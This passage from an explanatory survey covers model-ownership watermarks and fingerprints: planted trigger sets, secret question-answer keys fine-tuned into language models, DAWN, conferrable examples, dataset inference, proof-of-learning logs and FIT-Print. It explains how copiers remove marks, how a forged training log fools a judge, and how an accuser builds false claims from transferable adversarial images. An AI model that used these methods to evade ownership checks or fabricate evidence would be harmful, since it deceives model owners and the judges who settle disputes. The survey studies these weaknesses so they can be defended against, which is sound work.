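Jia and colleagues tried to make the mark survive copying by training the network to use the same units for triggers as for ordinary inputs. To make the triggers, the owner adds a small pattern to images from one class and labels them as a very different class. During training, the owner regularly shows the network these triggers together with real examples of the second class, and rewards it for representing the two groups similarly. The reward is highest when, inside the network, a trigger lies as close to the real examples as they lie to one another. A copier who queries the model only with ordinary inputs then also picks up features that respond to the triggers. Removing the mark should damage the surrogate's performance on the task.

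On average, surrogates kept more than 38% of these entangled marks, compared with less than 10% of the earlier kind, and the owner's model lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy. Jia and colleagues report that the owner could claim ownership of a surrogate with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. This is an improvement, but 95% confidence still allows one false accusation in 20 independent models. The triggers also share one planted label, so the calculation for random labels does not apply.

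*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) leaves the owner's model unchanged and marks the answers customers receive. It sits between the model and the customer and answers fewer than 0.5% of queries wrongly. Anyone who trains a surrogate on these answers plants the owner's trigger set in it, as with Krishna and colleagues' deliberately wrong answers.

The system needs to pick which queries to answer falsely in a way that is unpredictable but consistent, because a copier who got two different answers to the same query would know that one was false. It combines each query with a secret key to compute a 256-bit number that looks random but is always the same for that query. To alter 0.5% of answers, it changes an answer whenever the first half of the number falls in the lowest 0.5% of its range. It uses the second half to choose how to shuffle the highest probabilities so that a different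 label comes out on top. At this rate, a copier who sends 30,000 queries would receive about 150 wrong answers.

The owner can also use these answers to identify who copied the model. Different customers send different queries and so receive different wrong answers, and the owner can check whose set the surrogate repeats. Szyller and colleagues tested the system against two extraction attacks and put the chance of wrongly identifying a surrogate below 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10²⁰. The system lowered the model's accuracy by between 0.03 and 0.5 percentage points.

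Honest customers also receive wrong answers, because the system cannot distinguish them from copiers. One wrong answer in 200 may be tolerable in a service that sorts holiday photographs, but not in one that reads medical scans. The design also assumes that the copier believes every answer. Asokan, one of DAWN's designers, later acknowledged that a suitable rule for choosing which queries to answer wrongly is difficult to find. For example, changing one pixel makes the secret-key calculation produce an unrelated number, so a copier could send several nearly identical images and discard any answer that disagrees with the rest.

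### Tests of removal

Designers usually tested their own marks against a few attacks they chose themselves. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested published watermarks for image classifiers against the same large set of attacks and found that none was robust in practice. Some failed against existing methods for copying or modifying models that researchers had never tried using to remove marks. In his 2025 slides, Asokan still cites the study to support his view that watermarks tend not to be robust and make models less useful.

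Because a rival can remove the mark, its absence doesn't show that a suspect model is independent. A model that gives only 10 of 100 randomly chosen planted answers may be independent, but it may also be a copy whose maker removed the mark, or a surrogate trained on the outputs of the owner's model. A model that gives 90 almost certainly comes from the owner's model, even if a more careful rival could easily have removed the planted answers.

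### Secret questions for language models

In a language model, a trigger can be a secret question and the planted label a secret answer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced such keys in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. Despite the paper's title, the keys are watermarks, because the owner changes the model to add them. The owner briefly fine-tunes the model to give a particular reply to a confidential prompt, and later sends the same prompt to suspect models. An independent model is very unlikely to give an arbitrary planted reply by chance, because a language model has so many possible replies.

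An accuser might still see how a rival's model answers a strange question and then claim to have planted that answer. Russinovich and Salem (2024) designed Chain and Hash to prevent this. The owner writes a list of questions and a list of possible answers, and a cryptographic calculation over both lists assigns an answer to each question. The owner cannot choose the pairs directly, and a judge can repeat the calculation. With ten questions and 256 possible answers, an independent model that always replied from the list would match three or more of the planted answers about seven times in a million.

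Each question the owner asks reveals a key, which the rival can then record and block. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that an owner needs many keys. They planted 24,576 in an eight-billion-weight Llama model without making it noticeably worse, and many survived later fine-tuning. With that many, an owner could use a few in each test and plant a different selection in each customer's copy, so that the keys in a leaked copy would identify the customer it came from.

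In tests, keys have generally survived ordinary fine-tuning but done much worse against people trying to defeat them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that got past ten recent identification schemes while leaving the models useful. A rival that runs the suspect model on its own servers can leave the keys in the weights and refuse prompts that look like tests, or alter the replies before sending them.

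Secret keys also don't normally carry over to a rival's model trained on the answers to ordinary questions, for the same reason that surrogates of image classifiers lose their triggers. To mark such a model, an owner would have to mark the text it sends to customers, as some later methods do. An owner that released its model without planting anything has no secret questions to ask, so it has to look for something distinctive that the model already does.

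## From 2019: test inputs on which only copies agree

A fingerprint is an identifying feature that a model has without anyone planting it. Looking for one doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy and works on models already in use. The mistakes that a surrogate picks up from the owner's model can be evidence of copying, but independent models make some of the same mistakes. For example, any classifier can mistake a blurred photograph of a cat for a dog. From 2019, researchers therefore tried to construct inputs on which only copies would repeat the errors of the owner's model.

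Many of these inputs are adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with a calculated change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong label. To make one, an attacker works out how each pixel affects the model's scores, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label, and repeats this until the label changes. An adversarial example transfers if a model that was not used to make it also mislabels it. Examples often transfer between independent models trained on the same data, so to show copying, the owner needs examples that transfer to copies but not to independent models.

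### Inputs near the decision boundary

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) looked for test inputs on which only copies agree near the decision boundary, where a classifier's two highest scores are equal and a tiny change to the input can flip the label. Cao, Jia and Gong expected independent models to have different boundaries, and they expected fine-tuning or pruning to move a model's boundary only a little.

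To make a test input, the owner picks two labels, i and j, and starts from an image that its model labels i. It then changes the pixels to minimise

max(0, Z_i − Z_j + k) + max(0, Z_t − Z_i)

Here Z_i and Z_j are the model's raw scores for the two labels, Z_t is the highest score among the other labels, and k is a margin the owner chooses. The first term is zero once label j leads label i by at least k, and the second is zero when no other label scores higher than i. If i is "cat", j is "dog" and k is 2, the search can stop at scores of 5 for cat, 7 for dog and 1 for truck. A larger k puts the input further from the boundary. A modified copy is then more likely to give the same label as the owner's model, but so is an independent model.

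The owner makes 100 such inputs, sends them to the suspect model, and calculates the matching rate, which is the share of inputs that both models give the same label. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on three photograph collections, the matching rate distinguished fine-tuned and pruned versions of the owner's model from independent classifiers. For some of the modified versions, they reset and retrained the last layer, but every version started from the owner's weights in the other layers.

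A surrogate trained from random starting weights on the answers of the owner's model is much harder to catch. It learns roughly where the owner's model divides cats from dogs, but not the exact boundary, so an input just beyond the owner's boundary can fall on either side of the surrogate's. When Lukas and colleagues tested IPGuard on such surrogates, the average matching rate was 17.6%, compared with 16.3% for independent models.

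### Conferrable examples

Lukas and colleagues instead used surrogates to select the test inputs. The owner first trains 18 surrogates on its own training images, using the labels its model gives them. It also trains 18 reference models, which are independent models for comparison, on the same images with the correct labels. The score of a candidate input, for a particular wrong label, is

Transfer(surrogates) × (1 − Transfer(references))

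where Transfer is the share of the group that gives that wrong label. Lukas and colleagues call an input with a high score conferrable, because the owner's model passes the error on to its surrogates and not to other models.

An input that fools all 18 surrogates and none of the 18 references scores 1. An input that fools every model scores 0, since it doesn't help distinguish copies from other models. An input that fools all the surrogates and one reference scores 1 × (1 − 1/18) = 0.944, and one that fools 17 surrogates and no references also scores 0.944. The owner keeps only inputs that score at least 0.95, so with 18 models in each group, an input must fool every surrogate and no references to be kept.

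To find these inputs, the owner combines the two groups' average outputs into an approximate score for each label, then adjusts an image's pixels to raise the score. The search also pushes the owner's model away from its original answer and keeps the surrogates' answers close to that model's. No pixel can change by more than a set limit, ε.

Inputs that score almost perfectly on the 36 training models do less well on new ones. With ε at 0.01, new surrogates gave the expected wrong label 85% of the time and new reference models 42%. With ε at 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%. Allowing larger changes to the inputs therefore raised the rate more for reference models than for surrogates. Lukas and colleagues chose a different decision threshold for each ε, from 63% agreement at 0.01 to 87% at 0.15.

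With ten classes, random guessing would match only 10% of the expected labels. Independent models match far more because the wrong labels are not random. Many of the inputs are altered so that a cat is labelled a dog or a car a truck, and a model that mislabels a cat will usually label it a dog. Models trained on the same images also tend to share weaknesses. The calculation for randomly labelled trigger sets therefore does not apply here. Matching 50 out of 100 conferrable examples may be ordinary for an independent model, although the same score on a randomly labelled trigger set would be overwhelming evidence of copying.

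### A perfect score and two failures

On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues report an AUC of 1.0 for their method and 0.63 for IPGuard. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. IPGuard therefore gives the copy the higher score in 63% of such pairs. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

An AUC of 1.0 means that every copy tested scored higher than every independent model tested, but it doesn't show by how much. Cao and colleagues point out that a narrow gap is a problem in practice because the next model may fall on the wrong side of it. Lukas and colleagues obtained their AUC of 1.0 with only ten unseen surrogates and reference models. A test that wrongly flags 20% of independent models would still clear all of ten such models about one time in nine, so the perfect AUC does not establish a low rate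 of false accusations.

The gap was fairly wide in the other experiments. With ε at 0.025, agreement was about 30 percentage points higher for well-trained surrogates than for reference models. On 100 classes from ImageNet, surrogates trained from scratch agreed with the owner's model on 76 to 99% of the inputs, while reference models agreed on 34 to 61%. The fingerprint also survived fine-tuning, pruning 80% of the weights, a change of architecture, and extraction with Knockoff Nets. It was still detectable when the copier had correct labels for half of the training images.

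Two methods of copying defeated it. One was adversarial training from scratch, in which the copier trains the surrogate on adversarial examples so that it resists them. These surrogates gave the expected wrong label only 15% of the time, below the 75% threshold, and were as accurate as the owner's model (89.8% against 89.3%). Ordinary independent models score well above 15%, so the owner might infer from such a low score that the rival used adversarial training. But innocent developers also use it to make their models more secure.

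The other method that removed the fingerprint was transfer learning. The copier took a model already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the answers the owner's model gave for CIFAR-10 images. The copy was more than 80% accurate after a single pass through the images, which Lukas and colleagues suggest may be too little training for it to pick up the peculiar errors of the owner's model. The fingerprint survived when the copier had no CIFAR-10 images and used CINIC, a collection with the same classes that also draws on ImageNet. This failure is more serious in practice than the first, because starting from a pre-trained model is a normal way to build a classifier, so a copier could remove the fingerprint without intending to.

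### Comparing overall behaviour

Other researchers compared models in several ways, so that a copier could not escape detection by changing the answers to one kind of input. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines several measures of the difference between models in a tool called DeepJudge. Two of the measures need only query access. One compares how often each model gives the correct label for adversarial examples made from the owner's model, and the other compares the models' output probabilities. A tester who can inspect the suspect model can add four measures of its internal activity. DeepJudge sets a threshold for each measure using a group of independent models, and classifies the suspect model as a copy if more than half the measures fall below their thresholds.

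On CIFAR-10, each query-only measure separated all 30 fine-tuned or pruned copies from all 24 independent models. DeepJudge also detected surrogates made by two of three extraction methods. It missed those made by the third, which were 15 to 55 percentage points less accurate than the owner's models and so hardly worth selling. A copier who obtained the query-only test inputs and their labels could retrain the model to pass the test, but Chen and colleagues detected the retrained models with new inputs.

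Comparing labels does not work if the rival has adapted the model to another task, for instance by turning a general photograph classifier into one for flowers. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares how much the same changes to an image alter each model's outputs. The tester makes an adversarial version of each of several ordinary images, then measures the distance between a model's outputs for the two versions. Suppose these distances are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 for the owner's model on three images, and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 for the suspect model. The two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means exactly proportional. A model with distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 would have a similarity of only 0.30 to the owner's. The tester can make this comparison even if one model names dog breeds and the other names flowers.

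Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff on 144 pairs in which one model derived from the other. They counted a result as correct if the pair scored higher than all 71 comparison pairs of unrelated models, and ModelDiff was correct for 91.7% of the pairs. The 12 failures were all the surrogates in the benchmark that had a different architecture and were trained only on the other model's outputs. A rival with query-only access would be likely to build this kind of copy.

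Zest, a method introduced in *A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022), compares which parts of an image each classifier relies on. It makes many variants of each reference image by altering different patches, then fits a linear model to the changes in the classifier's output. The linear model's weights show how much each patch matters. Zest joins the weights from all the images into one list per classifier and measures the distance between the lists. This works even if the classifiers have different architectures.

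The instructions published with the code, *Zest-Model-Distance*, recommend dividing this distance by the average distance between at least five pairs of independent models, and treating a result below 1 as enough to claim that the two models are related. This rule is far too lenient for an accusation. Distances between independent models vary around their average, so roughly half of independent pairs would probably fall below 1.

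### A simpler test does as well

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, compared several of these methods with a much simpler one that needs no adversarial examples or surrogates. The owner collects ordinary images that its own model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. They call this the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's line that each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

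They also proved how much the owner gains by using its model's mistakes. Let α be the accuracy of the owner's model, α′ the accuracy of an independent model, and δ the share of all images on which the two give different labels. Where the owner's model is right, the models can differ only if the independent one is wrong, which happens on at most 1 − α′ of all images. The rest of the disagreement must fall on the mistakes of the owner's model. The share of those mistakes on which the models differ is therefore at least

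(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

If the owner's model is 90% accurate, the other is 92% accurate, and they differ on 14% of all images, then they differ on at least (0.14 − 0.08) / 0.10 = 60% of the images that the owner's model gets wrong. An exact copy would agree with the owner's model on all of them.

Godinot and colleagues gave each method 100 queries and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of unrelated models. All the methods except random images caught every unmodified, quantised and fine-tuned copy, but they differed on the harder cases. SAC (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) also uses images that the owner's model gets wrong, but it compares how similarly each model treats every pair of images.

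| Method | Pruned copies caught | Surrogates trained on probabilities caught | Surrogates trained on labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 94% | 64% | 12% |
| ModelDiff | 94% | 59% | 14% |
| Zest | 86% | 74% | 38% |
| SAC | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| Anna Karenina heuristic | 91% | 78% | 46% |
| Random ordinary images | 71% | 46% | 7% |

The simple test beat every method except SAC at catching surrogates, and nearly matched the best method at catching pruned copies. Zest was at a disadvantage because it normally uses 1,000 to 128,000 queries. The comparison did not include conferrable examples or DeepJudge.

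*FBI* (2022) had already found that ordinary images could work better than inputs near the decision boundary. With 100 queries and a 5% false-flag rate, its best way of choosing images detected 95.2% of copies, compared with 79.4% for images chosen at random and 66.9% for IPGuard. Godinot and colleagues caught nearly all pruned copies with IPGuard, but Chen and colleagues found that it missed them, so its performance must depend heavily on how the tester sets it up.

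Even SAC would be a poor basis for an accusation. In the earlier example of a market with 200 models and 4 copies, if the copies were surrogates trained on labels, about 80% of the models SAC flagged would not be copies.

### The choice of reference models

All of these methods need independent models to set the threshold, and the survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) notes that their performance is sensitive to that choice. Li and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among their reference models. If the suspect model is independent and comparable to n reference models, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false accusation is 1/(n + 1). This is 10% with 9 reference models and 1% with 99.

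That calculation fails if the suspect model naturally resembles the owner's more than the reference models do, as with the two Pythia models. Lukas and colleagues found that reference models trained on CINIC agreed with the owner's CIFAR-10 model much less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. A threshold based on CINIC models would therefore be too low for a rival that had independently used CIFAR-10. Architecture and accuracy may matter too. In the ImageNet experiment, the most accurate reference model had the highest agreement, 61%, while the least accurate agreed only 34% of the time.

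Weak reference models can also make a test look better than it is. For CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues used 80 independent classifiers, but 10 were random forests with about 40% accuracy and 10 were small networks with about 65%, compared with 91% for the owner's model. A rival would be unlikely to sell such weak models, so correctly clearing them is little evidence that a test works. Chen and colleagues chose more demanding comparisons, using independent models with the same architecture as the owner's, some of which were trained on the same data from different starting weights.

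The owner usually chooses both the reference models and the test inputs, so a dishonest owner could pick inputs that many independent models get wrong in the same way. Even an honest owner may not be able to afford suitable reference models. Lukas and colleagues' method requires training 36 models, and they acknowledge that it may be impractical where training even one is prohibitively expensive.

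## From 2021: training data as evidence, and the problem of false accusations

An owner usually keeps its training data private. Much of a copy's ability at the task comes from that data, either directly or through the owner's model. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses this to test for copying without planted marks or special inputs. The owner checks whether the suspect model behaves differently on the owner's private training examples than on similar examples that the owner never trained on.

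Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so they lie farther from it than fresh examples do. This distance is called the margin. A copy should also have larger margins on the owner's training data, though the effect should be weaker if its maker had only answers from the owner's model.

Maini and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to explain the difference. Each input has a useful part and D random noise values, each with variance σ². The classifier's weights for the noise are a sum over all m training examples, so each example's own noise contributes to them. When the classifier scores a training example, that contribution raises the margin by Dσ² on average, an increase that a new example doesn't get.

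The noise from all the other examples makes individual margins vary far more than this boost. With 50,000 training examples and D = 900, the boost is 900σ², but the standard deviation is about 6,700σ². Guessing from one margin whether an example was in the training set (membership inference) therefore succeeds only 52.6% of the time. Averaging over all 50,000 examples cancels most of the variation, and the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 1 in 10²⁶.

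### From margins to a p-value

Deep networks have no simple formula for the margin, so the owner estimates it by querying the suspect model. The owner adds a little random noise to an image, then keeps adding more in the same direction until the model changes its label. The total distance roughly measures the margin. Repeating this in 30 random directions gives 30 distances for each image. An owner with access to the suspect's weights can instead search for the smallest change to the image that produces each wrong label, but the random method often worked better.

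The owner trains a small network, the confidence scorer, to turn the 30 distances into a single score. It learns from distances measured on the owner's model for both private training examples and public examples. It gives lower scores to examples that look like training data.

The owner then scores equal numbers of private and public examples on the suspect model and compares the two averages with a t-test. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if private and public examples had the same average score. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, such as 0.01, the owner declares the model stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the test cannot show that a model was not stolen.

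Maini and colleagues report these approximate p-values for ten private examples, using only queries:

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's model itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned from the owner's weights | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Different architecture, trained from scratch on the owner's data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Distilled from the owner's model, using the owner's data | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
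| Surrogate trained on labels or probabilities for other images | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Surrogate trained on artificial images | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Independent model | 0.68 | 1 |

Ten examples were too few to identify the CIFAR-100 surrogates trained on other images. But in most cases, revealing fewer than 50 private examples brought the p-value below 0.01. Measuring the margins of 100 examples takes up to 30,000 queries.

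### Shared data without a copied model

One of the models that the test flagged most strongly was built without the weights or answers of the owner's model. It had a different architecture and was trained from scratch on the owner's data. On CIFAR-10, its p-value was much smaller than that of a surrogate trained on the answers of the owner's model. Maini and colleagues count such a model as stolen because they assume that the data was private and that the rival took it. But even if nothing had been stolen, because the rival had licensed the same data from the same supplier, the test would give the same result.

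The test can also flag a model that shares no training examples with the owner's. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, noticed that the independent model in the original experiments had been trained on the same public examples that the test used for comparison. Those examples would tend to have large margins on that model, the opposite of the pattern in a copy, so the model was unusually easy to clear.

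For a fairer test, Szyller and colleagues randomly split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs in half, then trained the owner's model on one half and an innocent rival's on the other. With ten private examples, the innocent model's p-value was about 10⁻⁸, and about 0.01 in the same experiment on CIFAR-100. Revealing up to 100 examples made the false result stronger, because more examples measure the same gap more precisely without showing its cause. Training the scorer on more data or making it larger did not solve the problem.

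Even in the linear model, the error rate of 1 in 10²⁶ depends on using the owner's whole training set. Szyller and colleagues calculate the chance of a false accusation when the owner uses only k private examples:

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. With Maini and colleagues' values for D and m, and k = 10, the formula gives 1 − Φ(0.15), or 44%. Deep networks can memorise more than this linear model, so the figure is not an estimate for them. But it does mean the theory doesn't support accusing anyone based on ten examples.

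Two companies could easily end up in the innocent rival's position, for instance by buying data from the same vendor or working in the same narrow field. A real thief can also evade the test. Szyller and colleagues simulated one who stole the whole dataset and used adversarial training, which had also defeated conferrable examples. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the test failed to identify either model as stolen. Adversarial training also reduced the models' accuracy, from 92% to 86% and from 73% to 60% respectively.

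To run the test, the owner also has to send its private examples to the suspect. This may be unacceptable, or illegal, if the examples are medical records.

### A log of the training run

Instead of testing the suspect model, an owner can try to prove that it did the work of training the disputed weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed keeping a log for this purpose. Training changes the weights W in many small steps:

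new W = old W − η × gradient

Training calculates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The owner saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every few steps, along with a record of the examples and settings used. A judge can start from any checkpoint, repeat the steps that follow, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Differences in hardware and software prevent an exact match, so the judge accepts any gap below a tolerance, δ. To save time, the judge can check only the few largest changes in each pass through the data.

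A thief who has only the final weights has no such log, and retraining would not reproduce those weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, trained the same network several times on the same data. The final weights of any two runs were on average 71.5 apart, farther than a typical run's weights were from zero (55.5). Jia and colleagues argued that reconstructing a believable history backwards from the final weights would take at least as much work as training.

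*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the first successful forgery of a proof-of-learning, but Fang and colleagues found that it worked only if the forger could choose how far apart the checkpoints were. Their own forgery does not need that control and takes almost no computation. The forger draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen weights, places checkpoints along it that are closer together than the tolerance, and claims to have used a learning rate near zero.

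Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and a weight is 0.500 at one checkpoint and 0.501 at the next. The judge repeats the steps with the tiny learning rate, which changes almost nothing, and gets 0.500. This is only 0.001 away from the logged value, so the judge accepts it. Another forgery exploits the judge's shortcut of checking only the largest changes in each pass. If the judge checks five, the forger does five genuine training updates per pass, makes them large, and invents the rest.

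Fang and colleagues suggest comparing the error with the size of the change itself. In the example, the log shows a change of 0.001 and the judge's repetition shows almost none, so an error of 0.001 is now far too large. This stricter check stopped all the forgeries known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove it would stop others, because that depends on unsolved questions about how deep networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a forgery-resistant version as an open problem. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a successful check shows only that a step is plausible. A forged log can also name different training data from the real log, and *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that it is then unclear which examples the model learned from.

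Liu and colleagues point out that even a reliable log would help in a dispute about copying only if the two models were identical, so a thief could defeat it by making minor changes to the weights. It would not help against a surrogate either, because the copier did train the surrogate and can produce a genuine log.

### An accuser who prepares a false claim

Liu and colleagues examined what a dishonest accuser could do with ownership tests, whose designers had mostly worried about dishonest suspects. They surveyed 16 published watermarks and fingerprints and attacked six of them.

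The attack turns Lukas and colleagues' method around. An honest owner looks for inputs that fool copies of its model but not independent models, while the dishonest accuser wants inputs that fool everyone. It trains its own model and several independent ones, ten in the CIFAR-10 experiment. It then changes an image's pixels, step by step, to increase

L(own model) + average L(independent models)

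where L measures how wrong a model's answer is. No pixel may change by more than 16 brightness levels, so a person can still easily recognise the picture. An image that fools all 11 models will probably fool a twelfth that the accuser has never seen.

The accuser publishes a timestamped commitment covering its model, the altered images and their wrong labels, then waits for a rival to release a model for the same task. In the dispute that follows, the evidence seems valid because the images match the commitment, the commitment is older than the rival's model, and both models give the listed wrong labels.

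The timestamp proves when the accuser chose the images, but not how. Images that fool models in general will also fool models built after the timestamp. The binomial calculation for randomly labelled triggers does not protect the rival either, because the accuser can pick the wrong label that models tend to agree on and claim to have drawn it at random.

Without timestamps, an accuser could query the rival's model and make images that fool only that model, which would make a false accusation harder to expose. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamped commitment.

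### Thresholds from honest tests

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judge sets the decision threshold before receiving any claims. To do this, the judge acts as an honest owner, makes a trigger set according to the rules, and measures how often other models give the expected answers. For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, the highest score among independent models (the "independent" threshold) was 28%, the lowest among known copies (the "extracted" threshold) was 87%, and the average over both groups (the "mixed" threshold) was 57.5%.

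Liu and colleagues made the extracted threshold especially hard for a false claim to beat. They produced the known copies by fine-tuning the owner's model on its own answers, so the copies resembled the original more closely than a surrogate trained from scratch would.

In the most demanding CIFAR-10 test, the innocent model had a different architecture from the accuser's and was trained on different photographs. It still gave the accuser's wrong labels for 94.3% of the images, well above both 57.5% and 87%, so the judge would have declared it a copy.

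Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces. They trained their own model on a public collection of celebrity photographs, without knowing anything about the architecture or training data of Amazon's model. Rekognition gave the expected wrong answer for 68.4% of their images. This is above both thresholds for conferrable examples, 28.5% (mixed) and 36% (extracted), so the judge would have wrongly found that Amazon had copied their model, which Amazon had never seen.

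The table gives the innocent model's score in each case, followed by the mixed and extracted thresholds in brackets. One of the schemes, a 2019 watermark by Zheng Li and colleagues, uses triggers that look like ordinary training images. Dataset inference scores measure the gap between private and public examples on a scale up to 100.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
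| Adi and colleagues' trigger set | 94.3 (29, 48) | 72.6 (23.5, 32) | 68.4 (42.4, 59) |
| Entangled watermark | 69.3 (32.9, 64) | 87.6 (37.5, 63) | 68.0 (2.9, 2) |
| Zheng Li and colleagues' watermark | 94.3 (61.5, 100) | 72.6 (65, 100) | 68.4 (55.5, 56) |
| DAWN | 69.3 (38.5, 76) | 87.6 (42.5, 82) | 68.0 (26, 45) |
| Conferrable examples | 94.3 (57.5, 87) | 72.6 (30, 46) | 68.4 (28.5, 36) |
| Dataset inference | 100 (81.4, 72.8) | 100 (69.6, 62.6) | 99.9 (14.1, 8.2) |

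The false claims beat the mixed threshold every time. At the extracted threshold, only Zheng Li and colleagues' watermark withstood them in all the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. But its extracted threshold in those tests was 100%, and a claim succeeds only if its score is higher than the threshold, so the judge would have rejected every true claim too. On Rekognition, where the threshold was 56%, the false claim succeeded. DAWN also withstood the false claim in the CIFAR-10 test shown here, but failed when the innocent model had the same architecture or the same training data as the accuser's.

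Dataset inference can give innocent models higher scores than real copies. On CIFAR-10, the highest score among independent models was 90 and the lowest among copies was 72.8, so no threshold could separate the two groups. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the false accusations that Szyller and colleagues found among models trained on similar data. An accuser can also raise an innocent model's score to 100 by altering the supposedly private examples used as evidence so that they have large margins on any model.

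A false claim also takes little computing time to prepare. For CIFAR-10, making the images took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training each independent model took 18 minutes. The accuser can use the same images against any number of rivals, and its own model doesn't have to be as accurate as theirs. An accuser's model with 75% accuracy beat all the mixed thresholds against a suspect model with 86.3%. The accuser does need data similar to the suspect's, so the attack may not work on models trained on rare or private data.

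### Letting the judge choose or check the inputs

The thresholds fail because the judge measures them on honestly chosen inputs and then applies them to inputs chosen by a dishonest accuser. The judge can correct this by training independent models and running the accuser's inputs on them. If these models also give the accuser's labels, the judge should reject the claim. This check would probably have exposed the CIFAR-10 fraud, because other independent models would also have scored far above the threshold.

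This is the most useful of the remedies, but the judge needs suitable data and enough computing power to train several comparable models. That is reasonable for small image classifiers but hardly possible for a leading language model. An accuser could also file repeated claims to learn how the judge's models answer, then make images that fool other models but not the judge's. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

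Alternatively, the judge could produce the test inputs. For a fingerprint, the judge can do this after a dispute begins, because making a fingerprint does not change the owner's model. For a watermark, the judge would have to supply the triggers before each model's release, even though few models end up in a dispute. The approach doesn't work for DAWN, because its triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, because the accuser can tamper with its training data beforehand.

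The accuser could also provide a cryptographic proof that it followed the rules. A proof for a fingerprint would have to cover the entire training of the accuser's model, which would take far too much computation. A proof for a watermark could not show that the accuser had picked the original images honestly.

Innocent developers can protect themselves to some extent with adversarial training. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it reduced the innocent model's agreement with the accuser's labels from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is well below the mixed threshold for conferrable examples but above the 29% threshold for Adi and colleagues' trigger set. Adversarial training also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It seems unfair to expect innocent developers to accept slower training and lower accuracy, particularly as real copiers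 can use the same technique to escape detection.

### Fingerprints with a fixed target

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make false claims harder by requiring the test inputs to produce a particular pattern. They first showed that false claims also threaten tests that compare models' overall behaviour, because the accuser can choose unusually easy images. Every competent model answers these correctly and with high confidence, so unrelated models look alike. On a dog-breed task, such images reduced ModelDiff's average distance between the accuser's model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies.

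With FIT-Print, the owner registers a target pattern in advance, such as a 16 × 16 logo of 256 bits. In one version, each bit comes from a pair of images, an original and a slightly altered copy. The judge compares the suspect model's outputs for the two images and sets the bit to 1 if their cosine similarity is at least 0.924, and to −1 otherwise. The owner adjusts the altered images until its own model and several modified versions of it produce the logo.

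The judge declares the suspect a copy if it gets less than 31.6% of the bits wrong, or at most 80 of the 256. A model that produced each bit at random would pass about one time in a billion. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, FIT-Print identified all 48 copies, including eight made by model extraction, and flagged none of the independent models in 144 checks. In the same experiments, IPGuard wrongly flagged 31% of the independent models and SAC flagged 40%. But 144 checks without an error could still occur with a true false-flag rate of about 2%, and the checks were not all separate trials, because they reused the same 48 models.

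The one-in-a-billion figure covers only chance matches, so it does not apply to a dishonest accuser who engineers one. Shao and colleagues simulated such an accuser by adjusting the images to produce the logo on several independent models as well. Other independent models still got too many bits wrong to be flagged. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a better attack would fail, and Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that one could succeed. DAWN and entangled watermarks also require specific wrong answers, and false claims passed their mixed thresholds in every test.

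The judge would also need to inspect the pattern and the images. If the two images in a pair are identical, any model produces a 1, so an accuser who registered a pattern of all 1s could claim any model as a copy. If the two images show different breeds of dog, any competent dog classifier should produce a −1. By mixing both kinds of pair, an accuser could get any logo it chose from a competent dog classifier. The judge should therefore insist that the pattern contains plenty of both values and that the images in each pair are nearly identical.

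FIT-Print also needs a trusted body to register and date models, test images and patterns. Shao and colleagues say none exists yet and suggest that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could do this.

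## From 2023: comparing the weights of two language models

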